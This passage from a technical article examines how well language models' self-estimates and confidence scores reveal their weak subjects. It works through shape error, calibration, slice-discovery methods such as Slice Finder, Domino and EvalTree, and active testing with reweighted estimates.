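| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.740 | 0.670 | 0.749 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.680 | 0.764 | 0.774 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.642 | 0.797 | 0.803 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.570 | 0.858 | 0.885 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.562 | 0.316 | 0.884 |

The flat profile was more accurate than the models' estimates every time. It had an advantage because it used the actual overall score, which came from marked answers, while the models had to estimate both their overall level and the differences between subjects. Shape error removes this advantage by measuring only the differences.

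### The shape error of a flat profile

Despite its 68-point underestimate, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had a shape error of 0.103, almost the same as GPT-5.5's 0.106. But a model with no strengths or weaknesses would get a similar shape error with a flat profile.

Suppose a model has a 93% chance of answering any question correctly, whatever the subject, and a session has three questions per subject. The model gets all three right in 0.93³, or 80%, of the subjects, so its measured accuracy there is 100%. In the other 20% its measured accuracy is 67% or less. A flat profile of 93% is off by 7 points in the first group and by an average of 29 points in the second:

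$$0.80 \times 7 + 0.20 \times 29 \approx 11 \text{ points}$$

This is a shape error of about 0.11, and all of it comes from luck in the measured scores.

Combining the 50 sessions reduces the noise, since each subject then has up to 25 different questions. GPT-5.5's shape error falls to 0.042, slightly better than the 0.051 of a flat profile. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's falls to 0.056, the same as a flat profile. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average estimate was about 25%, the score expected from blind guessing on four-option questions. The simplest explanation is that it estimated about 25% for every subject. Its low shape error would then not be evidence that it knows its relative strengths.

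For five of the 18 models, the model's own estimates had a lower shape error than a flat profile. The error was the same for one model and higher for the other 12. GPT-5.5 had the largest improvement, 0.009. GLM-5.1 had the worst result, with a shape error of 0.133 compared with 0.050 for a flat profile.

A profile can rank every subject correctly and still have a larger shape error than a flat profile. Suppose the true accuracies in three subjects are 90%, 85% and 80%, and the model estimates 95%, 80% and 65%. The model exaggerates the differences between subjects, so its shape error is 6.7 points, compared with 3.3 for a flat profile. Looking at the order directly is a better way to find the weakest subject.

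### Self-estimates on harder exams

Yin and colleagues also tested eight of the models on MMLU-Pro, a harder exam, with 15 questions in each of ten subjects. The table shows how well the estimates followed the scores, calculated here from their results for each subject. Errors are in percentage points, and a correlation of 1 would mean that the estimates rose and fell exactly in line with the scores.

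| Model | Mean accuracy | Mean self-estimate | Shape error | Shape error of a flat profile | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 51% | 77% | 15 | 17 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.4 | 60% | 84% | 11 | 12 | 0.35 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76% | 75% | 6 | 6 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.5 | 86% | 76% | 8 | 6 | −0.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86% | 74% | 9 | 8 | −0.17 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 86% | 86% | 7 | 7 | 0.32 |
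| Qwen3.6-Plus | 87% | 87% | 6 | 6 | 0.46 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88% | 78% | 8 | 8 | 0.42 |

Six of the eight correlations are positive, which suggests that the models' confidence partly reflects their relative strengths. But a score based on 15 questions is very rough. At 86% accuracy, its standard error is 9 points, while GPT-5.5's ten subject scores have a standard deviation of only 7. Luck alone could produce that much variation, so GPT-5.5 may be equally accurate in all ten subjects, and its negative correlation may also be due to luck.

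GPT-5.4-mini is a better test because its scores varied far more, from 20% to 73%. Its lowest self-estimate was 70%, for chemistry, where it scored 20%. But it also scored 20% in business, where its estimate was 80%, one of its highest. GPT-5.4's estimates also failed to show its weakness in maths, where it scored 40%. Its estimate for maths was 85%, slightly above its average estimate.

The estimates also varied much less than the scores. GPT-5.4's estimates ranged from 80% to 88% and its scores from 40% to 80%. Its $b$ in the earlier ordering formula was about 0.06, so a small error in one estimate could put two subjects in the wrong order.

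DeepSeek-V4-Pro's huge underestimate disappeared on this exam, where its average self-estimate almost exactly matched its accuracy. A model's level error can therefore depend heavily on the prompt and the list of subjects, and a correction measured on one exam can worsen the estimates for another.

The measured score can itself be unreliable. On a set of difficult reasoning tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted a score of 80% in sorting words alphabetically and got 0 out of 15. Claude Opus 4.6 predicted 94% and scored 13%, while Claude Opus 4.7 scored 93%. The scoring software looked for the exact target text, so it could have failed a list just for having commas in the wrong places. When a model predicts a high score and gets close to zero, someone should read a few of its answers before calling the task a weakness.

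### Predicting results on new questions

The estimates above describe answers that the researchers had already scored. A profile should also predict how the model will do on new questions. Yin and colleagues tested this with six small Qwen models that could use tools, building a profile from the first four questions in each subject and testing it on the next four.

The models' own estimates were more accurate than a single overall accuracy figure only for Qwen3-4B, where the average error was 21.6 points instead of 24.2. For the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, the estimates were off by 44.6 points and the overall figure by 19.0. Scoring each subject by the share of right answers on its first four questions was more accurate than the overall figure for only two of the six models. With four questions, one lucky answer changes a subject's score by 25 points, so this test could have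 missed real differences between subjects. Still, it shows that using a few marked answers per subject can be less accurate than ignoring the subjects altogether.

Yin and colleagues tested whether models could learn their strengths from conversations with users. Simulated users responded to each answer, and the model then made a new profile using a record of the questions and responses. For 15 of the 18 models, the new profile was worse than the one made without any record. Outside their own three subjects, the users rarely said clearly whether an answer was right. In one session, a user thanked a model for the information after it gave a wrong answer about how many Americans value free media.

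The profiles were much better when the record clearly marked which of 398 answers were right. GPT-5.5's profile scored 0.989 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's scored 0.995. Qwen2.5-7B's scored only 0.835, though counting the marks would have given a perfect score.

### Confidence in single answers

The models also gave a confidence percentage with each MMLU answer. The calibration error of these percentages is an upper limit on the gap between a model's average confidence and its overall accuracy, which is how overconfident or underconfident it was on average. The table compares this limit with the level error of the models' estimates for whole subjects. A minus sign means the model underestimated itself.

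| Model | Accuracy | Largest possible average error of answer confidence | Level error of subject estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 83% | 13 points | +1 point |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90% | 2 points | −23 points |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 91% | 7 points | −23 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 93% | 3 points | −6 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93% | 5 points | −15 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93% | 2 points | −19 points |
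| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 93% | 5 points | −68 points |

For the six models that scored at least 90%, average confidence in single answers was much closer to actual accuracy than the estimates for whole subjects were. This supports estimating overall accuracy with a profile built from confidence in single answers. For GPT-5.4, the subject estimates were closer on average.

The strongest models have small calibration errors on MMLU partly because the exam is easy for them. A model that gets 93% right and always reports 100% confidence is overconfident by only 7 points. If it kept reporting 100% on an exam where it got 60% right, it would be overconfident by 40 points. Low overconfidence on MMLU is therefore weak evidence that a model is well calibrated on harder subjects.

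A model can also be overconfident on one task and underconfident on another. Yin and colleagues found this in 12 of the 16 models with usable confidence figures. Their tasks were school maths problems, programming problems and function calls, where the model has to name the right software function and its inputs. The table shows the results on programming problems and function calls for three of those 12 models.

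| Model | Programming: score | Programming: confidence | Function calls: score | Function calls: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 91% | 42% | 64% | 96% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81% | 45% | 70% | 95% |
| GPT-5.5 | 85% | 54% | 97% | 93% |

All 16 models were more confident on the function calls, but eight of them scored higher on programming, so average confidence ranked the two tasks correctly for only half the models. The comparison may exaggerate the problem, since Yin and colleagues caution that these results also depend on how the software extracted confidence and scored each task. Still, someone relying on GLM-5's confidence would have marked programming as its weakest task, though it scored 91% there.

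### Self-ratings and predictions for single cases

*Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* provides another comparison of stated and built profiles. Four language models predicted outcomes from the rows of 31 tables on subjects such as health, finance and transport. The researchers measured performance by AUROC.

GPT-4o's ratings of its own ability, based only on a task description, were somewhat related to its performance, while the three weaker models' ratings were almost unrelated to theirs.

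The best predictor of a model's performance on a task was the spread of its probabilities, measured by their standard deviation. It explained about 60% of the variation in performance between tasks for GPT-4o and 27% for Llama-3.1-8B. A model that gives nearly everyone a 30% chance of high blood pressure isn't distinguishing between people, so it can't rank them well. A wide spread shows that the model is at least using the information in the rows, though its predictions may still be wrong.

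The spread of a model's probabilities was also useful for choosing tasks. GPT-4o-mini's average performance score was 0.72 across all 316 tasks, including the tests in which the models filled in a hidden column. On tasks where its probabilities had a standard deviation of at least 0.4, the average was 0.84. These models are old, so the exact figures may not apply to newer ones, but the spread is easy to recalculate because it requires no marked answers.

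On the extra tasks, only 19% of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's performance was between tables, and the other 81% was between columns of the same table. A broad subject label such as "good with medical data" would therefore have been little help in judging whether the model could predict a particular medical outcome.

Some columns are harder to predict than others. To allow for this, the researchers divided each model's score by the score of a conventional program trained on labelled data for the same task. The share of variation between tables then rose to 53%. GPT-4o-mini did have stronger and weaker fields relative to what was achievable, but differences in difficulty had mostly hidden them. A low score in one subject may likewise mean that its questions are hard for any system.

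### Better calibration and a worse order

In the experiment by Cho and colleagues, Qwen3-4B was better calibrated than Qwen3-1.7B but ordered the seven tasks slightly worse. That small difference means little, but Qwen3-4B's rank correlation of 0.61 is too low to be explained only by swaps between tasks with almost equal scores. It must also have misordered tasks whose scores differed more.

Elsewhere in the same work, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on these tasks was 52%, 61%, 64%, 74%, 84%, 85% and 88%. The scores of 61% and 64% are close, and so are the top three. If ranking the tasks by average confidence had reversed the order within both groups but had been otherwise correct, the rank correlation would still have been 0.82. Assuming the scores were similar in the confidence experiment, this ranking must have misordered at least one pair of tasks whose accuracies were more than 8 points apart.

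The number of answer options may explain part of this. WinoGrande, which tests what a pronoun or blank refers to, was one of the model's weakest tasks, at 61%. It has only two options per question, so the model's confidence could not fall nearly as low as on a question with four.

### Differences in the quality of confidence

The Metacognitive Profile Atlas also compares subjects, but by the quality of a model's confidence in each one rather than its ability. Cacioli found the highest average AUROC in the applied subjects, where the models were least accurate.

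The pattern across all the models held up fairly well when Cacioli redrew the questions at random 500 times. The applied group came first every time, and formal reasoning and natural science were each in the bottom two more than 90% of the time. After correction for the number of comparisons, the only reliable differences were the applied group's leads over every other group except factual recall. Sending low-confidence answers to a human reviewer is therefore likely to catch errors less efficiently in formal reasoning than in law or medicine.

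The profiles of single models are much less reliable. When a model's questions were split randomly in half, the typical correlation between the two halves' profiles was only 0.08, or 0.16 by another method of averaging. Overall AUROC was far more stable, with a correlation of 0.87 between halves across models.

The main reason is a shortage of wrong answers. AUROC compares right answers with wrong ones, and in a typical subject group a model got only 20 of its 250 questions wrong. A random half of the questions contains about ten of those errors, so a few unusual ones can change the result a lot. GLM-5's AUROC of 0.82 in the humanities was based on comparisons with three wrong answers.

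Cacioli ran GLM-5 again three months later. On the 598 questions in both runs, the six subject groups ranked in a fairly similar order (rank correlation 0.77). This is much higher than the correlations between halves, but the second run used the same questions, and the model's answers were marked the same way, right or wrong, on 98.5% of them. Repeating a test can show that a model behaves consistently without showing how it will do on new questions from the same subject.

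AUROC can also rise from one version of a model to the next for different reasons. Between Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, it rose from 0.71 to 0.80. Opus 4.5 was less confident when it repeated Opus 4.1's high-confidence errors, with average confidence falling from 89% to 81%. Between Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B, AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.77, mostly because Gemma 4 correctly answered 83% of the questions that Gemma 3 had confidently gotten wrong. Gemma 4 was still 91% confident, on average, in its answers to questions that only it got wrong.

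### Missing numbers and different confidence prompts

The default confidences of 50 in the first version of the Atlas show how easily software can create a false weak area. The share of GPT-oss-120B's answers with this default ranged from 59% in natural science to 74% in factual recall. Suppose the model's real confidence was 90% in both subject groups. Its average would then be 0.41 × 90 + 0.59 × 50, or 66%, in natural science and 60% in factual recall. Factual recall would look weaker by 6 points even though the model was equally confident in both.

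The first version of the paper also compared GPT-oss-120B with the smaller GPT-oss-20B and concluded that training mattered more than size. Cacioli withdrew that conclusion after finding the error. Removing the filled-in values still doesn't make the model's subject profile usable, because the answers with a real percentage aren't a random sample.

A different extraction problem affected DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. The program took the first confidence figure in each response, which on 82 questions was a provisional figure from the reasoning. These provisional figures averaged 82%, compared with 87% for the figures in the final answers. The error barely changed the model's AUROC, but it could matter more when comparing average confidence across subjects if one subject requires more reasoning than another.

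The form of the confidence prompt can change the result even when the software works properly. Twenty of the models had taken a separate test in which they decided whether to keep or withdraw each answer. DeepSeek-R1 withdrew 95% of its right answers on that test, so its decisions were useless as a confidence signal, yet its stated confidence percentages on MMLU had an AUROC of 0.77. Three Gemma 3 models made usable decisions about keeping answers, but their percentages barely separated right answers from wrong ones.

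Across the 20 models, the rank correlation between the two AUROCs was zero. The tests used different questions as well as different prompts, so the prompts may not explain the whole difference. But a good result with one kind of prompt doesn't show that another kind will work. Before building a profile, it is worth testing the exact prompt on a small labelled sample from the subjects being compared.

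### Confidence as a way to rank models

Ranking models by average confidence can put a much weaker model first, because models have different baseline levels of confidence. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, Mistral-7B answered 42% of the MMLU questions correctly, and its calibration figures imply an average confidence of almost 100%. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 93% correctly, with an average confidence between 91% and 95%.

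A 2025 study of medical questions found that less accurate models tended to be more confident, with a correlation of −0.40 between confidence and accuracy across models. Each model could still have been less confident in its weaker subjects.

Subtracting each model's average confidence removes the baseline but doesn't make the models comparable. Suppose model A's confidence in law is 10 points below its own average, and model B's is 5 points below. If A's confidence changes by one point for every point of accuracy, its law accuracy is about 10 points below its average. If B's changes by only a quarter of a point, its law accuracy is about 20 points below. Model B then has the larger drop in accuracy, although its confidence fell by less. Finding this out requires marking some answers from both models, and it is then simpler to compare their scores directly.

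## Grouping low-confidence cases into describable weak areas

The average confidence for a whole subject can hide a weak area within it. In the opening example, the model's mean confidence over 200 chemistry questions was 84%. Suppose 50 of those questions need a calculation, and the model's mean confidence is 60% on them and 92% on the other 150, which still gives 84% overall. "Chemistry questions that need a calculation" describes the weak area clearly enough for someone to write new questions and test the model on it.

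Finding an area like this requires properties to group the cases by. Some properties, such as subject or source, come with the questions. A program can add others, such as length, and a language model can label each question with the skill it tests. Images rarely come with useful properties, so researchers usually turn each image into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for images with similar content. They then group the images whose embeddings are close together.

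### A decision tree built on confidence

A *decision tree* divides cases with a series of yes-or-no questions. Here each question separates cases with high confidence from cases with low confidence.

1. Set aside a random half of the cases without looking at them.
2. List yes-or-no properties that someone can check by reading the question alone. Properties of the model's answer are no help in writing new questions.
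3. Put the remaining cases in one group. For each property, find the number of cases that have it ($n_1$) and don't have it ($n_2$), and the mean confidences of the two parts ($c_1$ and $c_2$). Then calculate the gain:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{n_1 + n_2}\,(c_1 - c_2)^2$$

4. Ignore any split that leaves fewer than 40 cases on one side or a gap of less than 10 points. Make the remaining split with the largest gain.
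5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 on each new group until no split qualifies.
6. Describe each final group by the yes-or-no answers that lead to it.
7. Sort the cases from step 1 into the same groups and calculate the mean confidences again.
8. Mark a random sample of those cases from each of the lowest groups, and some from the rest for comparison.

The gain is how much a split reduces the squared differences between the confidences and their group's mean. A gap in mean confidence between two big groups therefore gives a larger gain than the same gap between a big group and a tiny one.

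Suppose step 1 leaves 800 of 1,600 questions, and these have the averages from the opening example. Of the 200 logic questions, 120 use logical symbols and have a mean confidence of 50%, while the 80 in plain English have a mean of 80%. The table shows four candidates for the first split. The gain is calculated with confidences written as fractions, so 50% is 0.5.

| Property | Cases with it | Mean confidence with it | Mean confidence without it | Gain |
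|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses logical symbols | 120 | 50% | 86% | 13.3 |
| Is a logic question | 200 | 62% | 87% | 9.4 |
| Is a biology question | 200 | 91% | 77% | 2.8 |
| Needs a calculation | 50 | 60% | 82% | 2.3 |

The tree splits on logical symbols. Among the other 680 questions, it splits on whether a question needs a calculation, which now has the largest gain, 3.7. It then stops because the largest remaining gap is 9 points.

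| Final group | Cases | Mean confidence | Mean confidence on set-aside cases | Marked answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical symbols | 120 | 50% | 52% | 19 of 50 |
| Calculation, no logical symbols | 50 | 60% | 63% | 25 of 50 |
| Everything else | 630 | 88% | 88% | 38 of 50 |

The marks confirm both weak areas and narrow the original one from "logic" to "logic questions with symbols". The model is overconfident by a similar amount in all three groups, 12 to 14 points, so its confidence still ranks them in the right order.

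### Slice discovery with marked errors

Most published methods for finding weak areas start from marked errors. Researchers call a group of cases that share a property a *slice*, and the search for weak slices *slice discovery*. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) introduced Slice Finder, a program that searches data tables for slices such as "country = Germany and gender = male".

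Slice Finder compares a model's loss inside the slice with its loss on all other cases. The usual loss is *log loss*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true label. A slice has to pass a test of statistical significance and also have a large enough *effect size*:

$$\phi = \sqrt{2}\;\frac{\text{loss}_{\text{in}} - \text{loss}_{\text{out}}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{in}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{out}}^2}}$$

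Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the losses of individual cases. An effect size of 1 means that the two averages are about one standard deviation apart. Among the slices that pass, the program ranks those with few conditions and many cases higher, since they are easier to understand and matter more.

The researchers tried it on a classifier that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000, using census data on about 30,000 people. The log loss was 0.35 overall, 0.22 for women, 0.41 for men and 0.56 for people with doctorates. The largest problem slice was the 14,065 married people, with an effect size of 0.58. This isn't necessarily a fault in the classifier, because married people's incomes may be harder to predict from census data.

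Slice Finder can search with a decision tree or with a *lattice*, which tests each condition alone, then every pair, and so on. A tree puts each case in only one final group, so it can miss a weak area that overlaps with another. It can also produce slices too narrow to be useful, such as one from the census tree that had four conditions and contained seven people. When the researchers planted weak slices in artificial data, the lattice found them more accurately than the tree, and both did much better than ordinary clustering.

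Log loss requires the true label, so on unlabeled cases the same search can use entropy instead. Entropy is the average log loss the model would have if its probabilities were correct. The search then finds slices where the model is unsure, which may include some where it is usually right. It misses slices where the model is confidently wrong.

Disagreement with other models can also substitute for marked errors. In *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) train a set of new models and flag every case where most of them disagree with the original model. They then give the flagged cases substitute labels and train again, which helps the new models find more errors. On one wildlife photo dataset, a version of this method cut the error in estimated accuracy by at least 70% compared with earlier methods. The method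 requires training many models, so it suits small classifiers much better than large language models.

### Clustering images without labels

In image data, the property shared by the cases in a weak area is often not recorded. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Many patients with a collapsed lung already have a chest drain, so the classifier learns to look for the drain and misses collapsed lungs in untreated patients. Hospitals may not record which patients have a drain.

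Domino finds such groups in three steps. It turns the images into embeddings with a model trained on pictures and text together, clusters them, and then picks the phrase whose embedding best matches each cluster. The clustering maximises

$$\sum_i \log \sum_j P(S_j)\,P(z_i \mid S_j)\,P(y_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}\,P(\hat{y}_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}$$

where $S_j$ is cluster $j$, $z_i$ is the embedding of image $i$, $y_i$ is its true label and $\hat{y}_i$ is the classifier's prediction. A larger $\gamma$ gives more weight to whether the images in a cluster share the same type of error, and less to whether they look alike.

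*AIA²* (2026), a paper on finding groups with concentrated errors, explains why it helps to cluster inputs by both their content and the model's outputs. Clustering by content alone leaves out how the model behaves, while clustering by outputs alone lumps unrelated inputs together.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on photos, X-rays and brain recordings, in 1,235 settings that each had a known weak group. It found 36% of the groups, 12 points more than earlier methods. On photos, the description it ranked first was the group's name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the kind of weakness. Embeddings from an outside model worked better than the tested classifier's own activations, except where the classifier relied on a misleading clue like the drain.

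In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) removed the true label $y_i$ from the formula, so the clustering used only embeddings and the classifier's predicted probabilities. They divided chest X-rays into 15 groups and then used labels to measure accuracy in each. Most groups were about 90% accurate, but the method consistently found some below 60%. Grouping the same X-rays by 20 recorded attributes, such as age, sex and other illnesses, revealed no group that weak.

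The X-ray groups didn't match the recorded attributes, so someone would have to look at the images to work out what each group has in common. The groups of skin photos were easier to describe because they matched the size and colour of the lesions.

A classifier was only 5% accurate on one group of 738 skin photos, but a particular kind of lesion may not have caused the errors. Only 17 of the photos showed malignant lesions. When malignant lesions are this rare, most images that a classifier labels malignant may well be false alarms, and a method that groups images partly by predicted label can put those false alarms in the same group.

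These results show that the grouping can work without marks. Bissoto and colleagues found the weak groups by accuracy, so the results don't show whether mean confidence would have picked out the same ones.

### Skill trees for language models

For language models, the natural way to group cases is by skill. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) organises a test's questions into a tree of skills, from broad to narrow. The paper reports that on MATH, a set of competition maths problems, GPT-4o mini correctly answered 75.1% of the questions on counting combinations and arrangements, but only 49.1% of those on analysing geometric relationships with trigonometry.

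EvalTree builds the tree as follows.

1. A language model describes the skill that each question tests, without mentioning the question's specific content.
2. Another model turns each description into an embedding.
3. A clustering program divides the questions into groups, then divides each group again, and so on down to single questions. At each level it tries several numbers of groups and keeps the one that separates them best.
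4. A language model names each group by summarising the names of the groups inside it.

These steps don't use marks or even the tested model's answers. The program uses marks afterwards to find weak groups. Starting at the top, it tests whether each group's accuracy is significantly below a threshold. It reports a group as weak only if the accuracy of all its large enough subgroups is also significantly below the threshold. For example, if a model is weak in algebra overall but good at basic arithmetic operations, the program goes on to test the subgroups of algebra, because the real weakness may be abstract algebra.

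The test depends heavily on the number of questions. If the threshold is 70%, a model with exactly that accuracy has about a 3% chance of getting 22 or fewer right out of 40. It has an 11% chance of getting 11 or fewer right out of 20, which is also 55%. The smaller group would therefore not count as a weakness at the usual 5% significance level.

Confidence can replace the marks without changing the tree. The test would compare mean confidences instead of counting right answers, and its threshold would have to allow for overconfidence. For a model that is 12 points overconfident, an accuracy threshold of 70% corresponds to 82% confidence. Mean confidence is less noisy than accuracy in small groups. With 20 questions, its standard error is about 6 points if single confidences have a standard deviation of 25 points, compared with 10 points for a score based on marks. A tree built on confidence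 can therefore cover narrower skills, provided the model isn't unusually overconfident or underconfident in one of them.

Zeng and colleagues placed new questions in the tree by repeatedly choosing the nearest group. Accuracy on the new questions placed in weak groups was generally below the threshold. New training data aimed at the weak groups raised a model's accuracy on MATH 2.5 times as much as data aimed at maths in general.

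A weak group can also reveal a problem with the test. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers, GPT-4 ranked below much weaker models in a group of requests about sensitive communication. Many of these requests were toxic, and voters tended to prefer the models that complied.

### The lowest of many groups

Some group will always have the lowest average confidence, as with the ten subjects earlier, and the more groups someone compares, the lower that average will tend to be by chance. Suppose 40 groups of 50 cases all have the same true mean confidence, and individual confidence scores have a standard deviation of 0.25. Each group's average has a standard error of $0.25/\sqrt{50}$, or 3.5 percentage points. The lowest of the 40 averages will typically be about 2.16 standard errors, or 7.6 percentage points, below the true mean.

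| Number of equally good groups | Expected drop of the lowest, 50 cases each | Expected drop of the lowest, 200 cases each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.4 points | 2.7 points |
| 40 | 7.6 points | 3.8 points |
| 1,000 | 11.5 points | 5.7 points |

A program that tries every combination of properties can easily compare 1,000 groups, though many of them overlap, which somewhat reduces the drop that luck alone would produce. In the example tree, the calculation questions were 28 points below the rest, far more than luck could explain. A group 8 points below the rest would deserve little attention.

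Significance tests have the same problem. Chung and colleagues note that with eight tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 34%. With 40 independent tests, it is 87%. Slice Finder therefore starts with a limited budget for false alarms, which grows with each discovery. It uses the whole budget on each test instead of saving some for later, and it tests the largest slices first, assuming that many of the real problems turn up early. EvalTree doesn't correct for the number of tests, and Zeng and colleagues suggest a stricter threshold instead. *AutoSlicer* (2022), another slice-finding program, sets a minimum group size, which mainly speeds up the search but also removes the noisiest groups.

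The simplest protection is to calculate the averages again on cases that played no part in the search. If all 40 groups are equally good, the one that came last will on average return to the overall mean. If the groups really differ, part of the gap will remain. Let $u$ be the standard deviation of the real differences in mean confidence, $s$ the standard deviation of single confidences and $n$ the number of cases per group. With normally distributed differences,

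$$\text{expected gap on new cases} = \text{observed gap} \times \frac{u^2}{u^2 + s^2/n}$$

If $u$ is 5 points, a group of 50 cases that seemed 12 points below average will probably turn out to be about 8 points below. Related questions, such as ten about the same passage, should all go on one side of the split. Otherwise the same unusual passage can lower the average on both sides.

This check confirms only that the model's confidence is low in the group. Showing that its accuracy is also low still requires marking a sample.

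### Testing the description

A group can be weak even if its description is wrong. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) cites earlier work showing that a model that does badly on a discovered group often doesn't do badly on the full set of cases that fit the group's description. For instance, a group of 30 blurred night photos of dogs might be named "dogs", even though the classifier may do well on most photos of dogs.

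The set-aside cases don't fully solve this if the same clustering program assigns them to groups, because it will again pick out the blurred photos. A better test is to collect new cases using only the description. If someone writes 50 chemistry questions that need a calculation, and the model's confidence and accuracy on them are both low, the description is probably right. It also helps to write questions that should be easy if the description is right, such as the same questions with the calculation already done.

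Some methods describe a model's weak areas using concepts built into the model. *CB-SLICE* (2026) works with classifiers that first identify human-named concepts, such as the colour of a wing, and then use them to choose a label. These concepts can then explain the errors. The method requires data with complete and accurate concept labels, and a weakness that none of the concepts describes remains hard to find.

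A person can also help define the group. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) studied errors in detecting toxic comments. In their setup, an annotator confirms whether a chosen error belongs to a group, such as comments about one demographic. For several groups, asking about the cases whose membership was most uncertain gave competitive accuracy with 2% to 10% of the available membership labels.

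### Choosing which answers to mark

Marking the least confident answers first is an efficient way to find errors. *DeepGini* (2019) does this for image classifiers with the score

$$\xi = 1 - \sum_k p_k^2$$

where $p_k$ is the probability of label $k$. The score is the chance that two labels drawn at random from the model's probabilities would differ. For the classifier that gives "wolf" 70% and "husky" 30%, it is 0.42. If the 30% is split into 20% for "husky" and 10% for "coyote", it rises to 0.46.

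Suppose a model has answered 1,000 questions. It has low confidence in 200 answers, half of which are wrong, and high confidence in the other 800, a tenth of which are wrong. Checking 100 of the low-confidence answers will find about 50 errors, while checking 100 random answers will find about 18. Having more errors to compare makes it easier to see what they have in common.

But an evaluator would estimate an error rate of 50% from those 100 low-confidence answers, when the true rate is 18%. Hu and colleagues distinguish between selecting cases to find errors and selecting cases to represent the whole set. An evaluator needs the first kind of selection to describe a weak area and the second to measure how weak it is.

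### Active testing and reweighting

Active testing tries to do both. It still chooses cases at random, but gives some a higher chance of selection and then corrects the estimate for the unequal chances. *Active Testing* (2021) found that without this correction, the estimates clearly overstated the model's error.

The correction gives each marked case a weight. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021) derived the version that later work uses, the *levelled unbiased risk estimator* (LURE). For $M$ marked cases out of $N$,

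$$\hat{R} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} v_m \ell_m \qquad v_m = 1 + \left(\frac{r_m}{q_m} - 1\right)\frac{N-M}{N-m}$$

Here $\ell_m$ is the loss on the $m$-th marked case, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. $q_m$ is the chance that case had of being selected at that point, and $r_m = 1/(N-m+1)$ is the chance it would have had in a plain random draw from the $N-m+1$ cases still unmarked. If every remaining case has the same chance at each draw, all the weights are 1 and the estimate is the ordinary error rate. The weights are also 1 once every case is marked.

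With one marked case, the weight is just $1/(Nq)$, and it is easy to see why the estimate is right on average. Each case $i$ contributes its weighted loss multiplied by its chance of selection:

$$\sum_i q_i \cdot \frac{\ell_i}{N q_i} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \ell_i$$

The chances cancel, which leaves the true error rate.

Suppose each low-confidence answer in the example is four times as likely to be selected as a high-confidence one. Half of the selected answers will then be low-confidence, and the uncorrected error rate will be (50% + 10%)/2 = 30%. The weights are 0.4 for low-confidence answers and 1.6 for high-confidence ones. The corrected estimate is 0.5 × 0.4 × 50% + 0.5 × 1.6 × 10% = 18%, the true error rate.

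A plain random sample is also right on average, so active testing is an improvement only if it makes the estimate less noisy, as *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) explains. In the example, choosing low-confidence answers four times as often reduces noise as much as marking about 9% more answers at random. The best ratio is the square root of the ratio of the error rates, about 2.2 to 1, which is equivalent to marking about 20% more. At 5 to 1, the ratio of the error rates themselves, there is no gain.

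*Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) gives the ideal rule, which is to select each case in proportion to its actual loss. That would require knowing the marks in advance, so in practice a second model estimates the loss.

Bad estimates can make active testing worse than random marking. If a model is very confident in a wrong answer, that answer has a small chance of being selected and a large weight if it is. If its chance is a tenth of the average, its weight is about 10, so one such error can greatly change the result. *Active Surrogate Estimators* (2022) adds that poor weights from early selections stay in the estimate even after the selection rule improves. Giving every case a reasonable minimum chance of selection limits the effect of bad estimates.

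The best measure of confidence for choosing test cases may also differ from the best one for choosing training data. *Active Testing* found that selecting by entropy worked better than selecting by the uncertainty that more data could remove. Cases that are uncertain because they are ambiguous still affect accuracy, so an estimate of accuracy has to include them.

### Changing an input until confidence recovers

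Someone who has found a low-confidence case may still not know which part of it causes the problem. One approach is to look for a similar input on which the model is confident. For classifiers, Antorán and colleagues introduced a method called CLUE (*counterfactual latent uncertainty explanations*) in 2021. It uses a second model that can generate realistic inputs from a short list of numbers $z$, and searches for the $z$ that minimises

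$$H\big(x(z)\big) + \lambda\, d\big(x(z),\, x_0\big)$$

where $x(z)$ is the generated input, $H$ is the classifier's uncertainty about it, $d$ is its distance from the original input $x_0$, and $\lambda$ sets how much that distance counts. For a handwritten digit that could be a 4 or a 9, the result might be the same digit with the gap at the top closed. The difference between the two images shows which stroke made the classifier unsure.

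The generating model matters because a classifier's confidence can rise after tiny, meaningless changes to the pixels. But if that model never learned to produce a certain kind of input, its version may differ from the original in ways unrelated to the uncertainty.

An evaluator can do something similar with text by hand, for example by rewriting 20 of the chemistry questions so that the calculation is already done and changing nothing else. If confidence stays near 60% instead of returning to about 92%, the difficulty probably comes from something else these questions share, such as the topic. Higher confidence doesn't prove that the new answers are right, so someone still has to mark them.

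### Following uncertainty through an answer

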